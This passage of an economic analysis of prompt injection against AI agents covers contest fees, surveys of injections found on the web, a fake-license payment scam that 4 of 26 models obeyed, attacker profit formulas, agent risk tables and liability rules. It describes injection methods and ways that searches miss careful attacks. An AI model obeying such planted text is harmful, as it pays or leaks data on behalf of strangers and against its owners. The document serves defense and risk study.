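Between the first message and the last, the fee rose 42-fold, but the break-even success rate, which is the fee divided by the prize, rose only about threefold. It could never have risen much above 1.1 percent, because the prize grew with the fees. Late in the game, all earlier fees add up to roughly the current fee divided by 0.0078, and 70 percent of that sum is in the prize, so the fee is about 0.0078/0.7, or 1.1 percent, of the prize. After about 790 messages the fee would have reached its maximum while the prize kept growing, so the break-even rate would have started to fall.

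If the pot had stayed at $3,000, the last message would have cost 14 percent of the prize. A company that charges for access to its agent is closer to this case, because the fees it collects don't add to what an attacker can steal.

The fee also applied only to messages sent to the real agent. Freysa's code and instructions were public, so players could practice on a copy and pay only for the model calls, although they didn't know exactly which model the game used. A fee per attempt makes an attack more expensive to find only if the attacker has to test attempts on the agent that charges the fee.

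For the second game, the developers lowered the maximum fee to $20, explaining that the cost had made many people afraid to send messages. Someone won that game too, taking $12,920. With that prize and a $20 fee, a player needed only about a one-in-650 chance of winning to break even. A third game, with a $200 maximum fee, paid out $20,843.

A separate check on payments may protect money better than a fee does. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a contest in which people tried to make an AI payment agent at a simulated bank send money to recipients its policy didn't allow. The bank also had an authorization layer separate from the agent. None of the 853 attacks on the hardest level won its $5,000 prize. That result is still consistent with a success rate as high as one in 280, which would have made each attempt worth about $18 on average.

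### What honest users pay

Each of these measures also costs honest people something, and some of them pay much more than others.

| Measure | Cost to an honest user | Who may lose access |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per account | Waiting, or a blocked account after false alarms | Heavy users and people who share a connection |
| CAPTCHA | Several seconds of attention | People with poor sight or other disabilities |
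| Phone verification | A phone number that links the account to a person | People without a phone of their own |
| Identity document | Sensitive data that could leak | People without papers, or who need to stay anonymous |
| Proof of work | Delay and battery power | People with old devices |
| Fee or deposit | Money, and often a record of who paid | People without a card or spare cash |

Proof of work burdens users particularly unequally. Laurie and Clayton note that a puzzle taking ten seconds on a fast computer of their day could take an hour or more on a handheld one. Puzzles that depend on memory instead of processor speed reduced the gap to about a factor of four. Charging everyone the same amount of money also has unequal effects. A one-dollar deposit that a company would ignore may stop a poor customer from asking about a late delivery.

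Identity checks can be dangerous for people with good reason to hide who they are. An agent that takes reports of corruption or domestic violence might get fewer fake messages if it asked for a passport, but it would also lose many of the people it is meant to help. An attacker can still hide by buying an account verified with somebody else's phone number or document.

As with false alarms, the burden on honest people is heaviest when attacks are rare. If one message in 10,000 is hostile, a $1 fee takes $9,999 from honest senders for every dollar it takes from attackers. A CAPTCHA that takes 14 seconds uses up about 39 hours of honest people's time for each hostile message. Charging strangers makes more sense where most of them are hostile. Liu cites research by CipherTrust, an email security company, that found over 95 percent of email from previously unseen internet addresses was malicious.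 At that rate, a charge on strangers falls on at most one honest message for every 19 malicious ones.

Owners can therefore reduce the harm by imposing obstacles only where the risk is high. Motoyama and colleagues recommend starting with an obstacle that costs attackers little, such as a CAPTCHA, and adding a more expensive one just before the attacker would begin to make a profit. Google was already doing this in 2010, asking for a phone number only after suspicious activity, such as several sign-ups from one address. Gmail accounts had been offered at $8 per thousand, but then became hard to buy at any price.

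An agent can save its most demanding check for when someone asks for money instead of running it when they first write. If 2 percent of a shop's customers request a refund, the shop can ask those people to confirm the card they paid with and let the other 98 percent talk to the agent freely. An attacker can still send thousands of messages for a few cents, but each attempt at a refund now needs a real purchase on a real card. The shop already has that card on record, so honest customers don't have to provide anything new.

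## What attackers have been seen doing to AI agents

Most of the evidence on agents so far comes from contests and laboratory tests, in which people were asked to attack them. Two searches of the public web, both published in April 2026, found plenty of instructions that people had planted for their own reasons, but very few were attempts to steal anything.

### Fifteen thousand planted instructions

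For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections at 1.2 billion web addresses. Because tutorials and news articles about injection contain the same phrases, they then checked the matches and found that fewer than half were real injections. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000.

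The researchers found about 3,300 more through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387. They searched these two specifically for injections, so only the Common Crawl figures indicate how common injections are. The table covers all three sources. Some injections have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Injections | Websites |
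|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Forbid reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose a visitor as a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Website operators put 81 percent of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites, often in parts of the server's response that only software reads. Another 18 percent were in material that sites publish for other people, such as job advertisements. Only 220 injections, or 2 percent, were in comments and other user posts, where a stranger can write on somebody else's site.

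Probably far fewer than 15,000 people decided to plant an injection. An operator who adds one to a site's standard layout puts it on every page, and the 9,676 pages with injections in Common Crawl belonged to 285 sites. Across all three sources, 54 templates account for 95 percent of cases. One template appears on half of the 2,042 websites, so those sites may share software or an owner.

Planted text also tends to stay in place. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, two thirds already contained an injection then. This doesn't show whether injections are becoming more common, because the researchers didn't look for pages whose owners had removed one before October 2025.

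### How often the planted text worked

Khodayari and colleagues then chose 100 injections at random, each worded differently, and asked 13 models to summarize the pages the injections came from. Each model received every page in four formats.

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
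| An outline of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The server's full response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models reading plain text did worst, following 8 percent of the injections. The researchers think the other formats help because they let a model see that the text was hidden from human readers. Many pages in the longer formats were too big for some models, but this explains little of the difference, since leaving out the failed runs raises the HTML rate only from 1.1 to 1.4 percent. In six runs, a model recognized the injection and followed it anyway.

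The models had no tools, so the worst they could do was write a bad summary. An agent with tools might be easier or harder to mislead. But even at a success rate of 0.2 percent, an attacker would earn an average of 20 cents per agent visit if each success brought in $100. Low success rates alone therefore don't explain why so few people were trying to steal.

### Signs of theft and growth

Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, for familiar phrases. It used its Gemini model to assess the matches and then had people check the results. Some of the self-promotion seemed to come from automated marketing software. One site tried to send AI systems to a page of endless text, which could waste their computing time. Other pages had commands that would delete a user's files. The few attempts to steal data were cruder than methods researchers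 had published in 2025.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of pages in Google's malicious category grew by 32 percent. Google didn't say how many pages it found. If the count rose from 25 to 33, for example, the increase could easily be chance. The first search would have needed to find about 90 malicious pages to make chance an unlikely explanation, and more if several were on the same site.

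Security companies have reported more direct attempts at theft, though they also sell protection against them. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes a fake documentation site for a programming tool. The attackers hid text on the site saying that agents needed a $3 license, payable by card or cryptocurrency. They had also set up ten code repositories that linked to this site and others like it.

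Zscaler sent its own agent to the site with a simulated way to pay and no spending limit. Four of the 26 models it tested paid: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. A second site impersonated a cryptocurrency service and included instructions for AI systems to treat it as official. Two of the 26 models accepted it as official in at least one version of the test, but none did when they could also see the real site.

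It is unclear whether anyone lost money. The thieves' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the site asked for, so they may have come from earlier scams. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) mentions financial losses, but Zscaler documented none.

If 4 in 26 of the agents that can pay the thieves $3 do so, each visit by an agent that can pay earns them about 46 cents on average. Recovering a discovery cost of $2,000 would then take about 4,300 of these visits. If only one visiting agent in a thousand can pay, it would take about 4.3 million visits in total, which is a lot for the documentation of an obscure tool. Running several sites would help the thieves reach that total, and a discovery cost of $200 would reduce it to about 430,000.

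The security company Forcepoint found ten live prompt injections, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. The attackers' aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys. These examples show that attackers are trying this, but not how often they try or whether they succeed.

*AI Security Report 2026* (2026), from another vendor, Check Point Research, reports the sharpest growth. Detections of longer malicious payloads rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 percent of the prompts the company observed. Check Point considers long payloads typical of attacks through documents, web pages and agents, and infers that indirect injection is becoming more important. The headline in Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* states that indirect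 injections themselves rose fivefold, although the figure counts long payloads. New customers or a more sensitive detector could also have raised the number.

Criminals have also started using injections in email. In May 2026, Check Point Research described phishing messages with invisible text meant to get them past AI-powered filters. This may be one of the easiest ways to make money from an injection, because the AI system only has to let the message through, rather than pay someone or hand over files. After that, the attack is ordinary phishing, which criminals already know how to profit from.

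### Why an attack that works may not happen

Florêncio and Herley faced a similar puzzle in 2011. In one survey, 90 percent of respondents reused passwords across accounts and 20 percent had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates put the share of people who had an account hijacked each year below 5 percent.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* explains this with the argument from the dog's-name example, that an attack has to make money on average across all its targets. If too few people share a weakness, exploiting it loses money, so nobody does, and those few people are safe even though they did nothing to protect themselves.

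Florêncio and Herley apply the same reasoning to reused passwords. If 1 percent of people use their social-network password at their bank, and software can work out the bank username for 1 percent of them, a thief with 1,000 stolen passwords has about a one-in-ten chance of getting into a bank account.

Criminals may also pass up a profitable attack because they have a better option. Researchers found a clever way to use a stolen European payment card without knowing its PIN, but thieves had little reason to try it because European shops also accepted American cards, which didn't have PIN protection.

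The argument is weaker for agents, because agents built on the same model share many weaknesses, and unsuitable agents that visit a planted page cost the attacker nothing. Profit depends mainly on how many of the visiting agents have something to steal.

If we count every attack we haven't seen as unprofitable, no observation could prove the theory wrong. To test it, we need separate evidence about why attacks on agents are unprofitable.

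### Too few agents worth robbing

One possible reason is that most agents so far have had access to little worth stealing. Khodayari and colleagues found that planted text mostly targeted crawlers and scrapers, which collect pages and don't usually control anyone's money. A Forcepoint researcher told Infosecurity Magazine that a browser AI that can only summarize is low-risk.

If valuable agents are rare, attackers who have to work on each target individually need a way to find them. In Herley's example, one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, so the attacker has to find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest. An agent that publicly advertises its wallet gives attackers such a sign.

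If this explanation is right, theft should appear first where agents control money that is easy to take and hard to recover. The best-documented loss, from the Grok wallet, and the fake site Zscaler reported, which accepted cryptocurrency, both fit. But two cases are weak evidence, and cryptocurrency thefts are also easier for outsiders to notice.

### Better models and easier crimes

Another possibility is that models have become too hard to fool. Their resistance probably reduces the number of successful attacks, since 22 of the 26 models in Zscaler's test didn't pay. But if it were the main obstacle, we would expect to find many sophisticated attacks that had failed, and Google mostly found pranks and experiments. Attackers could have tested better methods on their own copies of agents and given up, which would leave nothing for Google to find. Still, the other four models did pay, so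 a determined thief would have had some targets.

Other evidence also suggests that criminals have easier ways to make money than hijacking AI agents. Check Point Research reports that they mostly use AI to carry out familiar attacks faster. One ransomware group, which had more than 330 published victims by May 2026, used AI to build its management software in three days. Criminals who want free computing can also steal access to AI services directly. In one campaign, thieves collected passwords and access keys from more than 30,000 exposed configuration files, and AI accounts were the most common type they found.

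Criminals also pay for AI tools. When hackers broke into WormGPT, a chatbot sold for crime, they exposed the payment details of more than 19,000 customers. Check Point reports that this market has since declined because buyers found the tools weak, and that most serious criminals use ordinary commercial models. Sellers on forums now offer kits for disabling coding agents' safety rules. These kits help criminals misuse their own agents, not take over someone else's.

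Criminals can be slow to adopt a new kind of attack even when it would be profitable. Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that developing an attack has a large fixed cost, so attackers put it off while their existing tools still work. They predict that mass attackers will prefer simple flaws and usually exploit only one in each version of a program, and data on two million attack signatures supported this. It took more than two years for attacks on new flaws to outnumber attacks on the old ones. Allodi (2018) also notes that a handful of software flaws carry a risk several orders of magnitude greater than most others.

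If the same is true of agents, attacks could remain rare for some time after they become profitable. But the delay may be shorter than it was for software flaws, because finding a working injection can be cheap and AI can do much of the search.

The evidence fits a combination of these explanations. Few agents have had access to anything worth stealing, and people with the skills to attack them have had other ways to earn money. Better models have made the attack less attractive, but they probably haven't been the main obstacle.

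### What the searches couldn't find

Attacks may also be more common than they look. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages that require a login, and it contains no private email or conversations with customer-service agents. Neither search would have found the 6,000 hostile emails in the HackMyClaw challenge or an airline customer talking an agent into an improper refund.

A website can also show an injection only to AI agents and send everyone else, including Common Crawl, a harmless page. Khodayari and colleagues looked only at text, so they would have missed instructions inside images, and their search phrases would have missed instructions in most other languages. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found injections in its own web traffic data. According to Khodayari and colleagues, some of these were obfuscated or appeared only as the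 page loaded.

Searching for known phrases also affects which kinds of attack are found. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99 percent of injections tried to replace the AI's task outright, but many of their search phrases were commands to do that, so the result partly reflects the search. Forcepoint's search also used such phrases, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. These searches can miss a page that merely claims a tool needs a $3 license, because it doesn't have to contain any of the phrases.

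These searches are therefore likely to find clumsy attacks and miss careful ones. Their results are good evidence that people who plant obvious injections on public pages rarely try to steal, but much weaker evidence that attackers in general lack skill.

Victims of large thefts would notice, and many would complain to a bank or the police. But owners who each lost $3 to a fake license might take it for a normal expense.

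### Why Google expects more attacks

Google expects injections to become more common and more sophisticated because attackers weigh costs against benefits, and both are changing. Hijacked AI systems used to be unreliable at carrying out an attacker's instructions. Today's systems can do more, which makes them more valuable targets, and attackers can use their own agents to automate their attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers' use of generative AI as moving toward an industrial scale.

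In terms of the profit formula, Google expects V to rise and F to fall. Agents that complete tasks more reliably also raise p once an attacker controls them. But newer models can be harder to hijack, which lowers p, and spending caps and delays lower m. Google's argument is plausible but doesn't establish which of these changes will be larger.

Researchers could test the prediction by repeating Khodayari and colleagues' search on later editions of Common Crawl, with the same phrases and checks. They should count websites as well as pages, so that one operator with a thousand pages doesn't look like a trend. They should also report attempts at theft separately from pranks and bot detection. New phrases would help find new attacks, but researchers would need to search the old editions for them too. They could also try each year's injections on the same set of agents with tools. If the success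 rate rose, the people writing the injections would be getting better at it.

Email providers could publish the number of injections per million messages, using the same detector each month. Payment companies could report how often owners dispute payments their agents made, and whether the disputed money goes to the same few recipients. This would reveal small thefts that no owner would think worth reporting.

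Criminal prices would be especially informative. If people began selling injections with a guaranteed success rate, the price would give an estimate of the cost of finding one that works. Prices for hijacked agents would show how much buyers expect to earn from them. If sellers offered thousands of agents for a few cents each, it would mean that hijacking had become easy but getting the money out had not, as happened with stolen bank passwords. It would be more worrying if prices rose while supply grew, because that would suggest buyers had found a reliable way to cash out.

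## Risk estimates for four kinds of agent

Hijacked agents have no market price yet, so anyone deploying an agent has to estimate the components of the risk and combine them. The estimates below cover four deployments: a public bot that only answers questions, a personal assistant that reads and sends email, a coding agent that reads public bug reports and holds access keys, and a shopping agent that can make payments.

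The attacker's profit is N(pmV − c) − F, as before. The operator is the company that runs the agents, and its loss depends on one more quantity, the harm per success, H. This is what a successful attack costs the operator and its users after any recovery:

**expected loss = N(pH + d)**

H can be very different from V. The misled trading agent's $16,000 of orders, for example, cost its owner only $5 to $20. The second formula doesn't include the attacker's costs or cash-out share, so an attack that earns the attacker nothing can still be expensive for the operator.

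### The inputs

Each cell gives a central value, with a plausible range in parentheses.

| | Question bot | Email assistant | Coding agent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per month, N | 10,000 (1,000–100,000) | 100,000 (10,000–1 million) | 2,000 (200–20,000) | 20,000 (2,000–200,000) |
| Success probability, p | 10% (5–25%) | 0.2% (0.02–3%) | 0.5% (0.1–7%) | 1% (0.1–15%) |
| Value per success, V | 5 cents (1 cent–$1) | $500 ($10–$5,000) | $20,000 ($500–$100,000) | $200 ($3–$5,000) |
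| Cash-out share, m | 20% (0–50%) | 5% (1–20%) | 2% (0.5–10%) | 18% (5–90%) |
| Attempt cost, c | 0.01 cents (0.01–5 cents) | 0.01 cents (0.01–14 cents) | 5 cents (1 cent–$1) | 0.01 cents (0.01–26 cents) |
| Discovery cost, F | $50 ($0–$200) | $2,000 ($200–$15,000) | $2,000 ($200–$15,000) | $2,000 ($200–$15,000) |
| Harm per success, H | 5 cents ($0–$10) | $500 ($50–$5,000) | $20,000 ($1,000–$200,000) | $60 ($10–$5,000) |
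| Reading cost, d | 1 cent (0.1–10 cents) | 8 cents (2–90 cents) | 10 cents (1 cent–$3.40) | 2 cents (1 cent–$3.40) |

The numbers of attempts are assumptions and are probably too high. If agents visited web pages at random and one page in 124,000 contained an injection, as in Khodayari and colleagues' search, they would need about 2.5 billion page views to encounter an injection 20,000 times.

The success probabilities can be compared with measurements, though these come from tests. For the bot, the range roughly matches the rates for different models in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*. For email, 0.2 and 3 percent are the single-attempt rates for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For coding, Digital Applied (2026) quotes 0.41 percent for Claude Fable 5, while VentureBeat gives 7.03 percent for the older Opus 4.8 without safeguards. For shopping, the central value is close to the rate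 for Claude Sonnet 5 in a browser without extra safeguards, which is 0.93 percent according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The upper end is the share of models that paid Zscaler's fake license fee.

The values of V and H for email and coding are assumptions. They reflect that most mailboxes contain little a thief can sell, while a few access keys open expensive cloud accounts. The cash-out shares for both are based on the prices of stolen bank passwords. The shopping agent's figures come from the earlier example of a bank transfer with a $200 cap, which leaves the attacker $36. The other side loses the $40 that banks don't recover, plus an assumed $20 for handling the complaint.

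Sending an input costs a hundredth of a cent, except that a bug report needs an account. These estimates use a 26-cent account that lasts for five reports. The low discovery cost reflects automated search. One of the attackers that Damianakis and Psounis compared needed 78 GPU-hours before its first attempt, or about $160 at an assumed $2 an hour. The high discovery cost is close to FAR.AI's minimum for breaking the best-protected chatbots.

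The reading costs for email come from HackMyClaw. Those for agents with tools come from *Persistent Billable State*, in which 51 of the 69 priced attack sessions cost more than 10 cents.

### What the attacker gains and the operator loses

At the central values, the first month looks like this:

| | Question bot | Email assistant | Coding agent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 200 |
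| Attacker's income | $10 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $7,200 |
| Attacker's profit | −$41 | $2,990 | $1,900 | $5,200 |
| Operator's loss | $150 | $108,000 | $200,200 | $12,400 |
| Loss per dollar of attacker's income | $15 | $22 | $50 | $1.70 |

The bot is the easiest of the four agents to fool but the least profitable target, because a successful attack yields only a few cents' worth of free computing. The operator's main risk is a large bill. For $1, someone with a grudge can send 10,000 messages that cost the operator $100 to read, or $1,000 if each message uses the full 10 cents allowed.

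The gap between the attacker's gain and the victim's loss is widest when the attacker takes information. A thief who sells an access key for $400 can leave its owner with $20,000 of damage. The gap is much smaller when the attacker takes money, because the thief gets most of what the victim loses.

Suppose 1,000 trading agents read the same false news item and 62 percent act on it. An attacker with enough capital to trade ahead of them would make about $6,200, or $4,200 after a $2,000 discovery cost. The agents' owners would lose between $3,100 and $12,400 by trading at worse prices. *Fake News, Real Crashes* found that changing how the agents work together can remove the attacker's profit. When several analyst agents reported to one trader, false news succeeded only 9 percent of the time, which would bring the attacker $900, less than the discovery cost. Having the agents debate each other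 hardly helped, and false news still succeeded 74 percent of the time.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table shows the email assistant's risk estimates when each input in turn is set to the low and high ends of its range and the others stay at their central values.

| Input changed | Attacker's profit | Operator's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,990 | $108,000 |
| Attempts: 10,000 to 1 million | −$1,500 to $47,900 | $10,800 to $1.08 million |
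| Success probability: 0.02% to 3% | −$1,510 to $73,000 | $18,000 to $1.5 million |
| Value per success: $10 to $5,000 | −$1,910 to $48,000 | No change |
| Cash-out share: 1% to 20% | −$1,010 to $18,000 | No change |
| Attempt cost: 0.01 to 14 cents | $2,990 to −$11,000 | No change |
| Discovery cost: $200 to $15,000 | $4,790 to −$10,000 | No change |
| Harm per success: $50 to $5,000 | No change | $18,000 to $1 million |
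| Reading cost: 2 to 90 cents | No change | $102,000 to $190,000 |

Uncertainty about any one of the six inputs is enough to change the attacker's estimated profit into a loss. An operator therefore can't use the estimate to predict whether criminals will attack its product. The estimate is more useful for comparing defenses, because the same uncertainty affects all of them.

The operator's loss also stays at $108,000 when the attacker's costs rise, unless the higher costs make the attacker send fewer inputs or give up.

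### What a tenfold change does

| | Email assistant | Coding agent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's profit at central values | $2,990 | $1,900 | $5,200 |
| Success probability cut tenfold | −$1,510 | −$1,700 | −$1,280 |
| Value per success cut tenfold | −$1,510 | −$1,700 | −$1,280 |
| Attempt cost raised tenfold | $2,900 | $1,000 | $5,180 |
| Cut in p or V that removes the profit | 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
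| Rise in c that removes the profit | 300-fold | 20-fold | 2,600-fold |

All three campaigns lose money if p or V falls tenfold, but they stay profitable if c rises tenfold. Sending costs so little that its price would have to reach 3 cents per email, $1 per bug report or 26 cents per visit by a shopping agent to eliminate the profit. An American phone verification also costs 26 cents, but an attacker who plants text on a web page doesn't need one for each visit.

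Cutting p or V by the same factor has the same effect on the attacker's profit, because the formula multiplies them. It also reduces the operator's loss equally if H falls along with V. In the coding example, a tenfold cut in either lowers the loss from about $200,000 to $20,000. But an operator can be much surer of a cut in V. If software refuses payments above $20, that limit holds even against attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas a tenfold fall in p has been measured only against the attacks in the test.

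These results also depend on when the defense is introduced. An attacker who has already paid for the discovery ignores that cost when deciding whether to continue. After a tenfold cut in p, each hostile email still earns about half a cent, so the attacker keeps sending. To stop a running campaign, a defense would have to cut p 500-fold for the email assistant, 40-fold for the coding agent and 3,600-fold for the shopping agent.

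### An attacker who wants one particular victim

Suppose a rival would pay $50,000 for the files that one company's agent can reach. The rival needs no buyer or money mule, so m is 1, and a single success is enough. The table uses whole-scenario success rates from Anthropic's July 2026 tests and a discovery cost of $2,000.

| Target | Chance that at least one attempt works | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
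| Claude Opus 5, 15 attempts from a fixed list | 2% | −$1,000 |
| Opus 5 coding agent with safeguards, 200 adaptive attempts | 10% | $3,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 15 attempts from a fixed list | 20% | $8,000 |
| Opus 5 coding agent without safeguards, 200 adaptive attempts | 32.5% | $14,250 |

A thief who could sell the same access for only $400 would lose money in every row. A $1 fee per attempt would add at most $200 to the rival's costs, which changes none of the results. If the files were worth $1 million, the expected profit would be $18,000 even in the first row. Safeguards that make mass attacks unprofitable can therefore leave a company with valuable secrets exposed, and its most dependable protection is to keep the agent from accessing those files.

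### When the people who could prevent harm don't pay for it

The estimates so far assume that the operator bears all the costs. In practice, the loss may fall on a user, a shop or a bank, which affects how much each party spends on defense.

Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, argue that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them doesn't suffer from the failure. Their best-known example is fraud at cash machines. American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually avoid a refund by claiming that their machines were secure, so the customer must be lying or mistaken. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore think this happened because bank staff knew complaints wouldn't be taken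 seriously and became careless.

The same applies to harm to strangers. A person might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping their own disk, but not to stop it from using their computer to attack Microsoft. Similarly, an owner might not pay to stop a hijacked email assistant from sending scams to other people.

When several parties can each reduce a risk, those the rules don't hold liable will tend to invest too little in reducing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to agents, noting that a human supervisor who approves an agent's last step can be liable for an error, while the designer of the memory system that caused it is not.

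### Who pays for a disputed purchase in 2026

Visa's October 2026 rules make cardholders responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if they had made the payment themselves. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that sells dispute services to shops, notes that the rules set no separate procedure for disputes about agents. These are its default outcomes:

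| Payment | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Through a card network's agent program, and the cardholder reports fraud | The bank that issued the card |
| With card details entered at an ordinary checkout | The shop |
| The cardholder accepts that the agent acted but disputes the item or price | The shop, unless the order matched the instructions |
| In stablecoins (digital currency tied to a currency such as the dollar) | The person whose money it was |

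No network rule makes the company behind the agent pay. Under OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, OpenAI doesn't fund refunds unless the law requires it. The Wallet does reduce the risk by requiring the user to approve each purchase with a check such as Face ID.

Some retailers have passed the loss to customers through their terms. According to Davies Meyer's *AI Liability 2026*, Target's terms have treated purchases by a customer's agent as authorized by the customer since March 2026, and Walmart has added similar clauses. American Express, by contrast, has promised to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by a registered agent's error, but it described this as future coverage and didn't say whether a hijacking counts as an error.

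The main protection for transfers from American bank accounts is Regulation E, which covers payments the customer didn't authorize. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* argues that someone who gives an agent access may have authorized its payments, even bad ones. A hijacking is a harder case because the instruction came from a stranger. Eliaszadeh, a specialist quoted in *AI Agents Can Move Money*, says a court could treat a hijacking like the theft of a password or decide that the customer had handed over the means of access. No court or regulator has settled the question. In Britain, the Treasury's consultation on payments by agents closed in October, and Chargeflow found no published response by mid-November.

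An honest shop that bears the loss can do little to make a customer's agent harder to fool. It can keep better records, and Chargeflow advises shops to log the agent's identity and the customer's consent for each order. Spending on these records helps the shop win disputes but doesn't prevent attacks.

### Courts, contracts and insurance

So far, courts have mostly dealt with agents' mistakes. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a customer after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information (Goryachev, 2026, *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?*). A question bot can therefore cost its operator more than the estimate above, even though it cannot issue refunds. A customer who had deliberately tricked the bot would presumably have a weaker claim.

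In August 2026, a US appeals court ruled on Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, whose shopping assistant works inside customers' Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court found Amazon unlikely to win under anti-hacking law because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The decision relied on the assistant's traffic going through the user's own computer, and it left open claims based on contracts or negligence.

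Suppliers may also be held liable. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* describes a case in which a US court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, whose software screened job applicants for employers. In the European Union, a revised directive brings AI systems under strict product liability from December 9, 2026, according to the website Agent Liability. The site concludes that the business that deployed an agent usually pays the harmed customer, and that any claim against the model's developer depends on the developer's contract with that business.

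Standard contracts cap the damages a supplier owes at 12 months of fees, according to an insurance industry report that Goryachev cites. Under that cap, a company that pays $1,000 a month for its coding agent could recover at most $12,000, about 6 percent of the estimated monthly loss.

Insurance covers only part of the risk. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a visible position, they claimed to cover the threat in about half of the pairings, left coverage unclear in just over a quarter and excluded it in a fifth. These figures describe what insurers advertise, and the contracts may cover less. For attacks that run up a computing bill, coverage was mostly unclear.

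AI exclusions are spreading too. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies by attaching standard forms, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The exclusions apply to injury, property damage and advertising claims, according to the law firm Fenwick, so they have little bearing on stolen money. Cyber insurance matters more for hijacked agents. Kovrr's *Does Cyber Insurance Cover AI Incidents?* (2026) reports that some insurers cap payouts for AI losses at close to a tenth of the policy limit, while others sell explicit AI cover and price it by how well the customer manages its AI. Under a one-tenth cap, a $1 million policy would pay about $100,000, half of one month's loss in the coding example.

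Insurers are most reluctant to cover failures that hit many customers at once. In 2006, Anderson and Moore gave the same reason for the weakness of cyber insurance, since one virus could infect thousands of firms running the same software. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that covers the combined losses if a widely used model fails everywhere.

### What liability does to a defense budget

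Suppose the email assistant's operator can buy a defense for $10,000 a month that cuts p tenfold, reducing the harm from $100,000 to $10,000. An operator that bears all the harm would save $90,000 and should buy it, but one that bears 5 percent would save only $4,500 and is better off leaving its users exposed. Unless it also fears losing customers, an operator should buy the defense only if it bears more than about 11 percent of the harm.

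*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) suggests that making the AI developer liable may not solve this. In the paper's economic model, a developer that becomes liable for accidents passes the cost to the companies using its AI through higher fees, and everyone's investment in safety stays the same. That result concerns firms that can adjust their prices to each other, so it applies less clearly to a user or shop that suffers the harm and has no such bargain with the developer.

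Other proposals try to put the cost on whoever can control the risk. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would make an agent's provider responsible when the agent exceeds its permissions, and the account holder responsible for fraudulent instructions. It suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an automatic system in which the provider puts money in escrow behind specific promises about the agent, and a user who can show from signed records that the agent broke one receives a set payment. The paper notes that a user today may depend on goodwill, as when the head of the coding company Replit publicly promised a refund after an incident.

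Automatic payments would give providers a reason to invest in prevention, but they would also reward users who hijack their own agents, because a signed record of the agent's actions doesn't show who wrote the hostile message.

### How openly to deploy

People who have seen the same test results disagree about how much freedom agents should have. Willison is cautious, despite the HackMyClaw result. He says an attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted text and can communicate with outsiders, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta." Leung and colleagues likewise conclude that a company considering insurance should first remove one of the three, because insurance doesn't replace a safer design.

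The best argument for caution is that better detection may never be enough. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that whether an agent should share information depends on the context, which an attacker can misrepresent. An email asking the agent to send a tax file to an accountant's new address could be honest or fraudulent, and a fraudulent one need not contain a suspicious command. An agent that refuses every doubtful request will also refuse legitimate ones. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, also considers general prevention impossible, though he thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. A reader replied that general prevention may be impossible only with current designs, which mix trusted and untrusted text.

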